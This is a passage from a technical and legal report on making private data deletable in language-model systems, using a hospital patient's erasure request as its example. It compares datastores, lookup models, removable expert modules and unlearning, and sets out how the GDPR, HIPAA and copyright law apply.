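| Encrypting the vectors and discarding the key | Makes the stored vectors unreadable | 2.5 milliseconds; recall falls from 100% to 90.4% | Links in the graph and earlier unencrypted copies |
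| Checking before scoring | Stops searches from using deleted vectors | Separate repair of the graph's links | The vectors on disk |

Rebuilding comes closest to the guarantee, because a new index made only from the remaining records has never contained the deleted one. Rebuilding would take far longer for a large hospital than for this small test, but the hospital could hide a record immediately and rebuild the index overnight. The hospital would then have to destroy the old index files.

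Chakraborttii and colleagues count rebuilding the index as a failure because an attacker might have copied it beforehand. Their own remedy, which encrypts vectors when the deletion request arrives, fails by the same standard, since they concede that vectors copied before then remain readable.

The hospital could solve this by encrypting each patient's text and vectors with a separate key from the start. Every backup would then contain only encrypted data, and destroying Dana's key would make all the copies unreadable at once. The software would still have to decrypt vectors in memory to search them, and the hospital would have to keep the keys out of its ordinary backups. It would also have to make sure that deleting a key erases it from the disk. In SQLite, a widely used small database, the ordinary delete command can leave the key in the file, which is the same problem as soft deletion.

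Checking before scoring means confirming that a record is still live before computing its distance from the query. This alone can leave some live records unreachable, because the only paths to them in the graph may run through deleted ones. Culatana and Li therefore add new links between live records. When they deleted records from one region of the store, as might happen if a clinic closed, their method found more of the true nearest neighbours than Faiss's own filter. It led by 4.3 percentage points with half the records deleted and by 42.2 points with 90% deleted. With random deletions it had no advantage, and a full rebuild was the most accurate. The method suits a system that must keep running between rebuilds.

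### Proof of deletion

Dana may also want evidence that the hospital did what she asked. Culatana and Li produce a certificate for sampled searches that lists, in coded form, the deleted records and the vectors each search used. An outside auditor can check that the two lists share no entries. Chakraborttii and colleagues instead produce a signed record of when the system replaced a user's key.

Both methods depend on an honest operator. Culatana and Li designed their certificate to catch software faults, and a dishonest operator could forge the search records behind it. The hospital's signature proves that it declared the key replaced, but not that nobody kept a copy. Neither method covers an old backup or a letter in another patient's file.

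Evidence of unlearning is weaker still. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (*Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, 2026) judged eleven unlearning methods on how well they forgot the chosen data, preserved the model's other knowledge, avoided revealing what had been deleted, and gave the provider evidence of deletion. None passed all four tests. The evidence of deletion was the average per-token difference between the log-probabilities that the old and new models gave a text. This difference should be large for deleted data and near zero for everything else.

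Tiwary and colleagues improved the results with a system that drafts each answer using the original model and rejects drafts to which the unlearned model assigns a much lower probability. But the original model was trained on the person's data, so the provider would have to keep using the weights that the person wanted it to correct.

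## Other ways to keep private data removable

SILO's weights never depend on high-risk text, so after the operator deletes a record from the datastore, the model has nothing to unlearn. But the model also learns nothing from that text in training. Researchers have tried two compromises. One trains the model on the text but keeps the facts in a database. The other confines what the model learns from each owner's data to separate weights, which the operator can switch off or delete.

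### Looking up facts instead of memorising them

A limited memory language model learns ordinary language from its training text but looks up facts in a database. (One version of the original 2025 paper calls it a "large memory" language model.) Its developers build it as follows:

1. An annotating model finds the facts in the training text and writes each one as an entity, a relation and a value. From "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769", it extracts "Napoleon", "birth date" and "August 15, 1769".
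2. Software stores these three parts in the database and inserts a lookup into the text just before the fact. The sentence becomes, roughly, "Napoleon was born on [Napoleon, birth date: August 15, 1769] August 15, 1769".
3. The model trains on the annotated text, but the training loss, the error that training tries to reduce, leaves out the value inside the lookup.

If V is the set of tokens in the looked-up values, the loss for a text x₁ … xₙ is

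loss = −(sum of log P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) over every token xₜ outside V)

The model therefore learns when to write a lookup and how to use the result, but gets no direct practice at producing the date unaided. The second copy of the date does count towards the loss, but by then the date is already in the text, so the model can copy it.

In use, the model writes an entity and a relation whenever it reaches a fact. Software turns them into an embedding, finds the most similar database entry and inserts its value. If no entry is similar enough, the lookup returns "unknown".

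The developers had GPT-4o annotate a small sample of Wikipedia, trained a cheaper model to imitate its annotations, and used that model to annotate the rest. The resulting database holds 54.6 million facts about 9.5 million entities. A model with 382 million parameters scored 31.9% on FactScore, which measures the percentage of statements in generated biographies that a reference source supports. An otherwise identical model trained in the ordinary way scored 14.0%.

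They also tested deletion on TOFU, which consists of 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. They taught a one-billion-parameter Llama model to use lookups, trained it on all the authors, and deleted the database entries for 5% of the data. A statistical test couldn't distinguish the result from a model trained without that 5%. The model's general ability did not fall, whereas NPO, one of the unlearning methods that Reisizadeh and colleagues tested, made the model less capable. But the developers assumed that the database contained every fact about the invented authors, and a hospital couldn't assume that its database contained every fact in its clinical notes.

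### Storing facts as free text

Many facts don't fit the three-part format. "Dana takes warfarin" does, but the reason her doctor chose it over another drug may not. *CO-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore stores short spans of ordinary text. When the model reaches a fact, it produces a marker. The software uses the model's internal vector at that point as the search query and inserts the closest stored span, and the model continues writing. Each entry records its source document, which would help a hospital find every entry that came from one patient's notes.

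The new method produced about 240 million entries from Wikipedia text, and a rebuilt version of the earlier method produced 145 million from the same text. The table shows scores for models with 360 million parameters (higher is better).

| | Ordinary model | Earlier lookup model | CO-LMLM | CO-LMLM with database off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 0.3 | 5.6 | 21.2 | 0.7 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 7.5 | 15.6 | 31.4 | 6.0 |
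| PopQA (lesser-known subjects) | 16.2 | 26.6 | 46.5 | 13.5 |
| T-REx (completing factual statements) | 46.3 | 47.4 | 47.4 | 27.4 |
| FactScore (biographies) | 10.0 | 22.9 | 34.2 | 18.7 |

CO-LMLM also predicted text better than the ordinary model, with a perplexity of 10.5 against 14.0 on Simple English Wikipedia, and it passed the TOFU deletion test. It sometimes failed to search when it should have, and forcing a lookup before each answer raised scores by up to 9.3 points. But when a version trained on web text got PopQA questions wrong, it was more often because the search returned the wrong entry than because the model didn't search.

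The last column matters most for privacy. With its database off, CO-LMLM answered nearly as many trivia and PopQA questions as the ordinary model, which keeps all its facts in its weights. It scored higher than the ordinary model on FactScore and did much worse only on T-REx. Lucky guesses may account for some of these scores, but the results don't show that CO-LMLM's weights are free of facts. Feldman and colleagues conclude that the facts had moved from the weights to the database because CO-LMLM's scores dropped when the database was off, but the ordinary model is a better comparison than CO-LMLM with its database on.

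### An audit of 12,228 deletions

After a fact is deleted from the database, a model can still give the answer because its weights contain it or because another database entry leads to it. Raeesi and Roed (2026) separated these two causes in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*. They tested the original 382-million-parameter model with the full database, then deleted a fact under all its known names and asked again, once with lookups on and once with them off. They repeated this for 2,038 facts with six phrasings of each question, or 12,228 tests.

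With lookups off, the model gave the deleted answer in only 0.11% of tests. With lookups on, it did so more often because the search found a neighbouring entry with the same answer. In one case, after the entry for the capital of the United States was deleted, the search found "Government of United States, seat of government, Washington, D.C.", and the model answered correctly.

How often this happened depended on the database. Raeesi and Roed used the original and twelve small ones of their own about countries, politicians and sports.

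| Database | Deleted answers still given |
|---|---|
| Original database | 0.7% |
| Each fact stored once | 3.7% |
| Facts stored under alternative names | 6.2% |
| Similar facts with different answers added | 7.2% |
| Other facts with the same answer added | 13.6% |

These averages combine very different results. In the last row, the rate for countries was 23% to 46%, depending on the phrasing. On direct questions about countries, the model's score fell only from 0.63 to 0.47 after deletion. The politicians database in the same row scored about zero even before deletion, which lowered the average. The 0.7% for the original database is four answers in 600 tests.

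One setting probably raised the rates by making the software return the closest entry, instead of "unknown", when no entry was similar enough to the query. A hospital could turn this setting off, but it would still have to find related entries when deleting a fact. If it deleted "Dana, anticoagulant, warfarin" and left "Dana, reason for regular blood tests, warfarin", the assistant could still name the drug.

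A neighbouring entry can also supply a wrong answer. After the same deletion in another database, the search found the entry for the largest city in the United States, and the model named New York City as the capital. A hospital's assistant could report a drug that Dana took years ago as her current one.

The 0.11% figure for the weights may understate how much they contain. In Raeesi and Roed's example of a test with lookups off, the lookup returned "unknown", which probably discouraged the model from answering from its weights. When the original developers turned off the database, their model still completed 38.5% of T-REx statements correctly, compared with 52.0% for its ordinary counterpart. Many of those statements are easy to guess, and that test accepted the right answer anywhere in the first five words. Still, the two figures are too far apart for either to establish how much the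 weights contain.

### Why this is weaker than never training on the text

A deletion is exact only if the weights don't depend on the deleted record, but a limited memory model's weights do depend on it. The training loss leaves out the values but includes the entities, the relations and the rest of each sentence. Suppose the notes contain the lookup "Dana, HIV medication". The loss excludes the drug's name, but training still makes that lookup more probable after Dana's name, so the weights may reveal her diagnosis even after the database entry is deleted.

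The values also affect training indirectly, because they are part of the context the model uses to predict the words that follow. If a hidden test result is followed by three paragraphs about its consequences, the model trains on those paragraphs. It also trains as usual on any fact the annotating model misses. A long account of a family quarrel may contain few short facts to extract, so most of it would go into the weights.

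A hospital could avoid these problems by training a lookup model only on public text and adding its notes to the database afterwards. With CO-LMLM, this means marking the facts in the notes and running the model over them once, without changing its weights. The notes would then stay out of the weights as completely as they would in SILO. Nobody has yet shown that a model trained this way on Wikipedia would look up facts at the right times when working with clinical shorthand.

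### Separate weights for each group of documents

The second compromise trains a model on all of a private text, including its facts, but keeps the effects in a removable part. Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) designed such a system in *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture* for organisations whose staff have different permissions. They divided the private text into "security domains", such as the documents of one project. They trained a separate adapter, a small set of extra weights, on each domain and left the public model's own weights unchanged.

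When a user enters some text, the system works in three steps:

1. It rules out the adapters for domains that the user may not read.
2. It compares the embedding of the user's text with an average embedding for each remaining domain and picks the three best matches, with a bonus for domains that have more training data.
3. It runs the model once with each of the three adapters and combines their predictions.

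Adapters that predicted the text so far well count for more in the combination. The share of adapter j is

wⱼ = P(text so far | adapter j) ÷ (sum of the same probability over the chosen adapters)

If one adapter assigned the text three times the probability a second did, and the third assigned it almost none, their shares would be about 0.75, 0.25 and 0.

Hidden domains play no part in these steps, so the design satisfies non-interference. A faster version for large numbers of domains seems to fall slightly short of this, because it sorts the domains into clusters in advance using data from all of them. A change to a hidden domain could therefore move a readable one into a different cluster and alter which adapters the system picks. The slower version avoids this by comparing the text with every readable domain.

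Tiwari and colleagues tested the design on GPT-2 with 50 Reddit forums as the domains. Access to one forum lowered perplexity by 11.5% on average compared with the public model. Access to all 50 lowered it by 38%, compared with 48% for a single model fine-tuned on all the forums, which can't restrict access. With 79 code repositories and a different model, the reductions were 44% to 62%, compared with roughly 75% for fine-tuning on everything. Keeping the domains separate therefore lost some of the benefit of training on the data together.

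The system did nearly as well when users couldn't access the forum their text came from, as long as they could access many others. It added at most 1.9% to the response time, but only because it ran the three adapters in parallel on three graphics cards.

### Combining data that owners can't share

One company held all the data in that design. *FLEXOLMO* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) adapted the idea for owners who can't show each other their data, such as hospitals. FlexOlmo is a mixture of experts, a model in which each layer has several alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a router chooses a few for each token.

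Normally, developers train the experts and the router together on all the data. With FlexOlmo, each owner starts with the same public model and adds a second expert, which is a copy of the public one. The owner trains only the copy, keeping the public expert active but frozen. Because every owner's expert is trained alongside the same frozen public expert, the owners' experts are compatible even though they were never trained together. When Shi and colleagues left this step out, the average score in a smaller test fell from 46.7 to 38.8.

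The owner also trains a router vector rᵢ, which starts as the average embedding of a sample of the owner's documents. The operator then collects the experts and their vectors without seeing any of the documents. For a token with internal vector x, the router gives expert i the score

scoreᵢ = rᵢ · x + bᵢ

and uses the four experts with the highest scores. The correction bᵢ is negative for the owners' experts, because each of them has competed only against the public expert in training. To remove an owner's data, the operator deletes that owner's expert and router vector.

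Shi and colleagues tested this with seven datasets that stood in for private ones, including news, code, mathematics and Reddit posts. The full model has 37 billion parameters and uses 20 billion of them for each token. It averaged 52.4 on 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model. That is a 24% improvement, although the figure in the abstract is 41%. Much of the gain came from mathematics, where the score rose from 8.2 to 48.5, and code, where it rose from 1.1 to 17.2.

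A smaller version with four experts allows a comparison with ordinary training on all the data.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public model | 36.9 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
| Trained on all the data together, same computation but half the data | 46.3 |
| Trained on all the data together, twice the computation | 51.5 |

Training the experts separately therefore achieved about three quarters of the improvement that pooling all the data gave (10.9 points of 14.6).

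When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert from the full model, the model became worse at writing news and changed little on other tasks. They describe removal as complete, which is true of the basic design because no other expert has learned from the removed data. Removal is less complete after an optional last step, in which the operator retunes all the router vectors together on public text selected for its resemblance to each owner's data. Every vector then depends slightly on every owner's data. This step raised the full model's average score only from 51.3 to 52.4. A group of hospitals that wanted complete removal could skip it, or repeat it each time a member left.

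### Modules for single users

FlexOlmo makes it easy to remove a whole hospital's data but not to remove just one patient's. If Dana's hospital has trained an expert on all its notes, removing hers means retraining that expert without them. To avoid retraining, a hospital needs much smaller modules.

*Separable Expert Architecture* (Schneider, Schoenegger and Bariach, 2026) gives each user of an assistant a personal module of about 2 to 5 megabytes. The module contains a preference for certain subject experts, vectors that shift the model's style, and a very small adapter trained on the user's preferred answers. All other weights are shared and are never trained on users' data. To delete a user, the operator overwrites and removes the folder that holds the module.

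Tiwari and colleagues considered one adapter per user too expensive for millions of people. At 2 to 5 megabytes each, modules for a million users would take up only 2 to 5 terabytes, so training and updating them would probably cost more than storing them.

Schneider and colleagues at Microsoft AI tested the design with two small models and four synthetic users, each interested in a different subject. The modules measurably changed the assistant's answers. Before a deletion, the operator runs the assistant without the user's module and checks that the word frequencies in its answers match those in stored answers from the unpersonalised system. This check passed 82% of the time with one model and 89% with the other.

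Both sets of answers come from the same shared weights without the module, so they differ only through random sampling, and the failures are not evidence of leftover data. The passes are weak evidence of deletion for the same reason. The operator runs the check while the module still exists, and a backup copy wouldn't affect the result.

Modules for users also don't suit the hospital, which needs to delete data by patient. If each clinician had a module trained on the notes they wrote, traces of Dana's treatment could be in the modules of everyone who treated her, and the hospital would have to retrain all those modules. To delete her data in one step, it would need a module for each patient.

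### Millions of switches in one model

In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) tried to make very small units of data removable without giving each one its own module. In each layer of their model, 500 neurons are active for all text, and another 8,000 form a shared pool. A random-number generator seeded with the source's name picks 100 neurons from the pool for each source.

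Every source trains the 500 shared neurons, so training on one source can overwrite what they learned from another. A source's own 100 neurons face much less interference, so they learn its particular details first. Once they have, further training does little to store those details in the shared neurons too. The shared neurons still learn information that many sources repeat.

Ghosal and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia, treating each of about six million articles as a separate source. To remove an article, they used the neurons of the most similar other article instead. The model then lost most facts found only in the removed article and kept facts that other articles shared. On average, the results closely matched those of a model retrained without the article. Two ordinary unlearning methods damaged related facts as fast as they removed the target facts.

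In a second test, the researchers removed the Harry Potter books from their model and then retrained it on the text. Fewer than ten training steps reversed ordinary unlearning, but their model resisted this attack.

Switching off a private source, though, resembles soft deletion, because the source's details remain in the weights. Anyone who has the weights and knows the source's name can work out which neurons it uses and switch it back on. The operator can set those neurons to zero permanently, but about 75,000 other articles also use each one (6 million × 100 ÷ 8,000). If neurons are assigned to articles at random, permanently deleting 80 articles would zero about 63% of the pool. The Wikipedia results are for switching articles off, so they don't show how well the model would work after many permanent deletions.

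The hospital would also have to put all of Dana's notes under one identifier so that they count as one source. If each note counted as its own source and 12 of them mentioned lithium, the model could treat her lithium treatment as shared knowledge.

### What modules can learn

Tiwari and colleagues expect retrieval to work well for specific questions, and training to work better for writing style, specialist vocabulary and knowledge spread across a large body of text, but they don't test this. Their view fits the earlier example of a drug side effect that shows up only across many patients' notes. A module trained on all those notes might learn the side effect.

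A limited memory model could learn the notes' style, but it would be less likely to learn the link between drug names and diagnoses. If the annotating model marked both as facts, the training loss would exclude them, and the limited memory model would get little training in predicting one from the other.

Smaller modules are easier to delete but can learn fewer patterns that span many people's data. A module for one patient can't learn what thousands of patients have in common, and separate hospital modules would miss a side effect too rare to show up in any one hospital's data. Shared neurons could learn it, but they would then depend on every patient's data, including data from patients who later asked for deletion.

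### What a retained module can leak

Until the operator removes it, a module can leak its training text like any other trained model. Shi and colleagues tested this with 10,000 documents from their mathematics dataset. They prompted each model with the first 32 tokens of a document, sampled ten continuations, and counted the document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90% similar to the original. They extracted 0.1% of the documents from the public model, which had never trained on them, 1.6% from a model trained only on the mathematics data, and 0.7% from FlexOlmo with the mathematics expert.

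These rates are low, but they come from mathematics pages, which poorly represent clinical notes. When Ronaghi and colleagues prompted a medical model with the details in an appointment reminder, nearly all its outputs contained some text copied from the patient's records. Shi and colleagues recommend that owners of sensitive data train their experts with differential privacy, which would probably make the experts perform worse.

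Permissions also apply only to a module as a whole. If the psychiatric ward trains a module on all its notes, the hospital can keep the billing office from using it, but can't let a nurse use what it learned from some patients' notes and not others. With a datastore, the hospital can set permissions for each document.

Switching a module off protects its data only from people who reach it through the operator's system. Schneider and colleagues point out that a thief could load a stolen module onto a public copy of the base model, and they recommend encrypting modules and limiting how long operators keep them. In FlexOlmo, the hospital gives its expert to another organisation from the start, so if it later withdraws, it has to trust that organisation to delete every copy. A stolen datastore would be worse in one respect, because it can contain the notes in full. But the hospital would know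 exactly whose notes were in it, whereas it couldn't tell how much of anyone's record a thief could extract from a module.

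## How data-protection and copyright law treat the design

The main European law on personal data is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers any information about a person who is or could be identified. Most of its duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. Processing includes much more than training a model. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, lists collection, storage, organisation and retrieval as examples in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). A hospital that keeps patients' notes in a datastore instead of a model's weights is therefore still processing them. It needs a legal basis, and patients keep their rights over the notes. The datastore makes many of those rights easier to honour, but it does not remedy unlawful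 collection.

### Whether weights contain personal data

A hospital's datastore of readable patient notes clearly contains personal data, but regulators have disagreed about whether model weights do. If weights trained on the notes count as personal data, patients can ask the hospital to correct or delete their information in the weights, but the hospital has no reliable way to do so. Otherwise, those rights don't apply to the model.

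The best-known argument that they don't count is in the HmbBfDI's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper from Hamburg's data-protection authority. It runs as follows:

1. A model works with tokens. The name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and none of these refers to anyone.
2. Training stores only the relationships between tokens, such as how often "ller" follows "Mü".
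3. The EU's Court of Justice has treated items such as internet addresses and vehicle numbers as personal data because they point to a particular person or that person's property. Tokens and their relationships don't.
4. Extraction attacks don't change this, because the court counts only means of identification that are lawful and don't take disproportionate effort. Attackers need expertise, and they need the training data to check their results.

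Hamburg's data-protection authority (HmbBfDI) holds that people can demand access, correction or erasure for a system's inputs and outputs, but not for the model. It cited its Danish counterpart, which compared a model to a statistical report in 2023.

The first two steps are weak because a database also breaks text into small pieces that refer to nobody, and what matters is whether someone can recover the information. The HmbBfDI answered that a model generates new text each time and that nobody could rebuild its whole training set, but one recovered diagnosis is enough to harm a patient. The fourth step depends on evidence, and Ronaghi and colleagues' extraction of text from patients' records weakens it. The point about checking results still has some force, though, because someone who tried this without access to the notes couldn't be sure which parts were real.

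Other German regulators took a different view. Baden-Wuerttemberg's authority noted in October 2024 that a person may be identifiable from the numbers that encode data, according to a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*. The federal commissioner (BfDI, 2025) said language models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word. Hamburg's authority reportedly gave up its position in 2025, at a Cologne court hearing about Meta's AI training.

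The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which Ireland's regulator requested, rejected any general rule that models are anonymous. Personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and information can relate to a person even in a form that only a machine can read. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract any person's data directly from the model or obtain it through queries, even by accident. Regulators must consider all the means anyone is reasonably likely to use, and may reach different conclusions about a public model and one that only a company's staff can use.

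The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) said that a model can't be anonymous if its purpose is to answer questions about specific people using personal data it was trained on. A hospital assistant fine-tuned to recall patients' notes would be such a model, so its weights would contain personal data no matter how well it resisted attacks.

California law also conflicts with Hamburg's view. Under AB 1008, a 2024 amendment to the state's consumer privacy law, personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems capable of outputting it. But the consumer law largely exempts patient records that medical privacy laws already cover, so the amendment matters more for a retailer's assistant than for a hospital's.

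### A test that compares two versions

The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), another draft, make the test more precise. They treat anonymity as relative, so the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another that has no realistic way to identify anyone. They also describe how to tell whether a conclusion about a person depends on that person's data. Let D be the original data, D′ the same data without one person's records, and A the process that turns the data into whatever the organisation wants to call anonymous. For a language model, A is training. There are two possible outcomes:

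- If someone can draw the conclusion from A(D) but not from A(D′), it depends on the person's records.
- If someone can draw it equally well from both, it comes from knowledge about people in general.

Data fails the European Data Protection Board's "No Inference" criterion when a conclusion drawn from it depends on an identifiable person's records and could affect that person's rights or interests. The board's draft says that prompting a model can produce such conclusions. Data that fails is not necessarily personal, but the organisation must investigate further.

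The datastore strategy passes this comparison for the hospital's notes. The model never trained on them, so its weights are the same with or without any patient's notes, and A(D) = A(D′). No conclusion drawn from the weights alone can depend on those notes, and the hospital doesn't have to run any attacks to show this.

A hospital that had trained a model on its notes would have a much harder case to make. Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026), in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*, point out that an attack may fail only because it was too weak. A test that wrongly flags one record in 1,000 would flag about one of 1,000 training records even if nothing leaked, so a leak affecting two or three people wouldn't stand out. Yet the risk has to be insignificant for each person. Brännvall and colleagues also describe a company that tests its model, releases it, deletes the training data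 and then receives an erasure request. The company can no longer test the model for that person's data, and it can't withdraw weights that others have copied.

The comparison covers only data that the base model never saw, so the weights may still contain personal data from public sources.

The strategy's effect on the hospital's legal position depends on which view of weights is right. If the HmbBfDI's 2024 view were correct, moving the notes into a datastore would give the hospital more duties, because patients' rights wouldn't apply to the model but would all apply to the datastore. On the EDPB's view, the hospital has those duties wherever the notes are kept, and the datastore gives it a practical way to fulfil them. Under both views, the strategy moves the notes out of weights, whose legal status is disputed, and into a datastore, whose status is clear.

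### What changes for each duty

The most detailed official guidance on such systems is the 2025 *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* from the DSK, the joint conference of Germany's federal and state data-protection authorities. It covers systems that retrieve text from a vector database into the model's context, mainly those run on an organisation's own machines. The table combines its conclusions with the technical findings of the earlier sections.

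| Duty | Notes in the weights | Notes in a datastore |
|---|---|---|
| Have a legal basis | Needed for training | Needed for embedding, storing and retrieving |
| Keep no more than necessary | Hard to reduce after training | Operator can remove documents at any time |
| Give people access to their data | No reliable way to list it | Operator can look up entries by source record |
| Correct errors | Requires retraining or further changes to the weights | Operator replaces the entry |
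| Erase data | Requires retraining or unlearning | Operator deletes the entry and its copies |
| Keep data secure | All users query the same weights | Operator can set permissions for each document |

The first row is the only one in which the datastore brings no clear advantage.

### Legal basis and purpose

Min and colleagues wrote that the GDPR obliges organisations to obtain consent before processing people's data. That is a mistake. Consent is one of six legal bases, and the EDPB says that none ranks above the others. For private companies that scrape the web to train models, it considers consent an unlikely basis, because the company usually has no contact with the people concerned. Most rely on "legitimate interest", which has three conditions:

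- The interest is lawful, clearly stated and real.
- The processing is necessary for it, and no less intrusive method would work as well.
- The interests and rights of the people concerned don't outweigh it.

A datastore could affect the second and third conditions. If a company could get equally good results by retrieving records, it would have more trouble arguing that it needed to train on them. Under the third condition, the DSK accepts that retrieval may count as a safeguard that tips the balance towards the company, but only if it goes beyond what the law already requires. Regulators would decide this case by case.

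The operator still needs a legal basis for the store itself, as the DSK says explicitly for both embedding and storage. An operator who fills a store with scraped forum posts can't assume that people consented by posting in public. The EDPB adds that a website's failure to publish a robots.txt file, which tells automated scrapers which pages to avoid, doesn't count as consent. Its draft concerns scraping for training, so it applies to a scraped datastore only by analogy.

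Health data needs a further justification, because the GDPR prohibits processing it unless a specific exception applies. One exception covers medical care. A hospital could probably rely on this exception for an assistant that helps clinicians treat their own patients, but less easily for one it planned to sell.

The hospital must also keep to the purpose for which it collected the notes. The DSK tells operators to check whether embedding documents still serves that purpose, since it makes them searchable by meaning and prepares them for a language model. The DSK also warns that the model may combine a retrieved note with what its weights contain about the same person. If it had trained on a court judgment about a patient's operation, it could link the lawsuit to the patient's current treatment, and the answer might not show this. Permissions on the datastore can't prevent this, because the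 information about the lawsuit is in the model's weights.

### Minimisation and accuracy

Data minimisation means processing only the personal data that a purpose requires. An operator can leave unnecessary documents out of a datastore and delete old ones under ordinary retention rules. The DSK points out that this doesn't reduce the personal data in the base model. But since the datastore supplies the facts, the operator may be able to use a smaller model that has memorised less, and run that model on its own machines.

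The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. If a clinician corrects a drug dose in the store, the system can use the new figure in its next answer. The DSK warns, however, that a model may answer from its training even when a retrieved document contradicts it. It suggests instructing the model to answer only from the retrieved sources, though the model may not always do so. It also says that operators must check that outside sources are accurate and lawful, and that web searches usually fail this requirement.

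### Informing people and giving them access

Organisations that process people's data must tell them. In one EDPB example, a developer who collects up to 20 years of forum posts with no direct identifiers to train a model may publish a general notice, because contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort. In another, a developer who fine-tunes a model on recent messages from 5,000 named members of a closed group must inform each of them. A hospital is closer to the second case, since it knows who its patients are and how to reach them.

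People can also ask what data an organisation holds about them. According to the DSK, this right and the rights to correction and erasure apply to prompts, outputs, source documents and the vector database, whether or not the model contains personal data. A patient's request could therefore cover a log of prompts that quotes her notes. The DSK considers it generally workable to fulfil these rights for the datastore, but a largely unsolved problem for language models.

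The GDPR rights of access and erasure are harder to use with a store of scraped text. If the operator doesn't need to know who wrote a post, the GDPR doesn't require it to collect more data to find out. To use these rights, the person would have to supply enough information to identify the post as theirs.

### What the right to erasure requires

Dana, the former patient who wants her notes deleted, may not be entitled to have all of them erased. Many countries require hospitals to keep medical records for a fixed number of years, and the GDPR exempts from erasure data that an organisation is legally obliged to keep. But that obligation may cover only the official record, not the copy in the assistant's datastore. If so, the hospital could delete her notes from the datastore and keep them in the records system, where the assistant can't access them. It couldn't do this if it had trained the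 assistant on her notes.

Soft deletion, which hides a record but leaves its vector on disk, probably doesn't satisfy data-protection law. The EDPB's 2024 opinion treats encoded information as personal data if someone can realistically recover it, and Chakraborttii and colleagues recovered names from deleted vectors. They recovered almost nothing from real hospital notes, so a hospital could argue that its leftover vectors are anonymous, but it would have to keep defending that claim as attacks improve. It would be safer to follow the DSK, which describes deletion as removing both the database entries and the source material.

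The EDPB's *Guidelines 5/2019* concern requests to search engines to stop showing particular links, which a search engine can do while the page itself stays online. The hospital controls the stored record, so it can't rely on these guidelines to justify hiding a record instead of deleting it.

### Security and outside providers

The DSK sees access control as one of the design's main advantages. For this reason, and because the data doesn't stay in the model permanently, it accepts that organisations may process even health data and criminal records this way if they meet the other legal requirements. *AI in a nutshell 1*, from Bavaria's data-protection commissioner (BayLfD), likewise says that strict separation between customers, with the right settings, keeps one organisation's internal data from reaching other users of the same model.

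These conclusions depend on access controls that work. The DSK also warns of membership inference and of false documents planted in the store.

If a hospital sends retrieved notes to a commercial model, removing the patients' names first doesn't necessarily take the text outside the GDPR, even if the provider can't identify anyone. According to the EDPB, a company that processes data on a hospital's behalf must judge from the hospital's perspective whether the data is personal, and the hospital can usually tell whose note it is. The provider would therefore have its own legal duties. By contrast, similar extracts may be anonymous for an independent research institute that receives them and decides for itself how to use them.

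### A base model with unlawful training data

A datastore doesn't cure a legal defect in the model that reads from it. The DSK says that an unlawfully trained model remains one when an operator adds retrieval. The EDPB distinguishes three situations in which a developer has trained a model on personal data without a legal basis:

- The model still contains the data and the same organisation uses it. Regulators decide case by case how far the original breach affects the later use.
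- The model still contains the data and a different organisation uses it. Regulators look at whether that organisation made suitable checks, such as where the data came from and whether a court or regulator had found a breach.
- The developer has made the model anonymous. The original breach should not affect the model's later use, although the GDPR still applies to any new personal data that the system processes.

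Most hospitals would be in the second situation, because another organisation has usually trained the base model. In its 2024 paper, the HmbBfDI took the more lenient view that a breach in training never affects the legality of using the model. A hospital that relied on that view now would be taking a risk. An openly licensed corpus can still contain personal data, so a hospital using SILO would have to make the same checks.

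### American health records and proposed European changes

In the United States, HIPAA, the main federal law on health records, gives patients the right to see their records and request corrections, but no general right to have them erased. It also requires hospitals to control who can see the records. The datastore's advantages for access, correction and permissions therefore matter under American law too, but exact deletion matters less unless a state law or contract requires it.

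In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to adopt the relative view of anonymity and confirm that legitimate interest can justify developing and operating AI. The amendments would also create a limited exception for sensitive data that remains in a training set or model despite efforts to remove it. These changes would mainly help developers who train on personal data, which would reduce one legal incentive to use a datastore. They would do little for the hospital's datastore, because its records clearly identify patients.

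The EDPB based both of its July 2026 drafts on the existing GDPR. Consultation on them ran until 30 October 2026, according to Hunton's *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Anonymous Data, Web Scraping and Blockchain*, so the final versions may differ.

### Copyright

American law allows some unlicensed copying as "fair use", and courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user copied and the effect on its market. Min and colleagues argue that a datastore strengthens this defence because the operator can name the source of a prediction, display a copyright notice and remove a work on request. They also suggest that an author could allow a work in the datastore but not in the training data, or receive payment whenever a stored work contributes to a prediction.

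*SILO Language Models* acknowledges that the design doesn't eliminate legal risk. An operator may still need permission to store a work when naming its source isn't enough, and the system can still copy stored text into an answer. Neither attribution nor opt-out is one of the four fair-use factors, which also weakens the fair-use argument for the design. A datastore holds complete copies of works, whereas a model memorises most of its training text only partly or not at all. On the amount copied, the operator of a datastore could therefore be in a worse position than a developer who trained on the same books.

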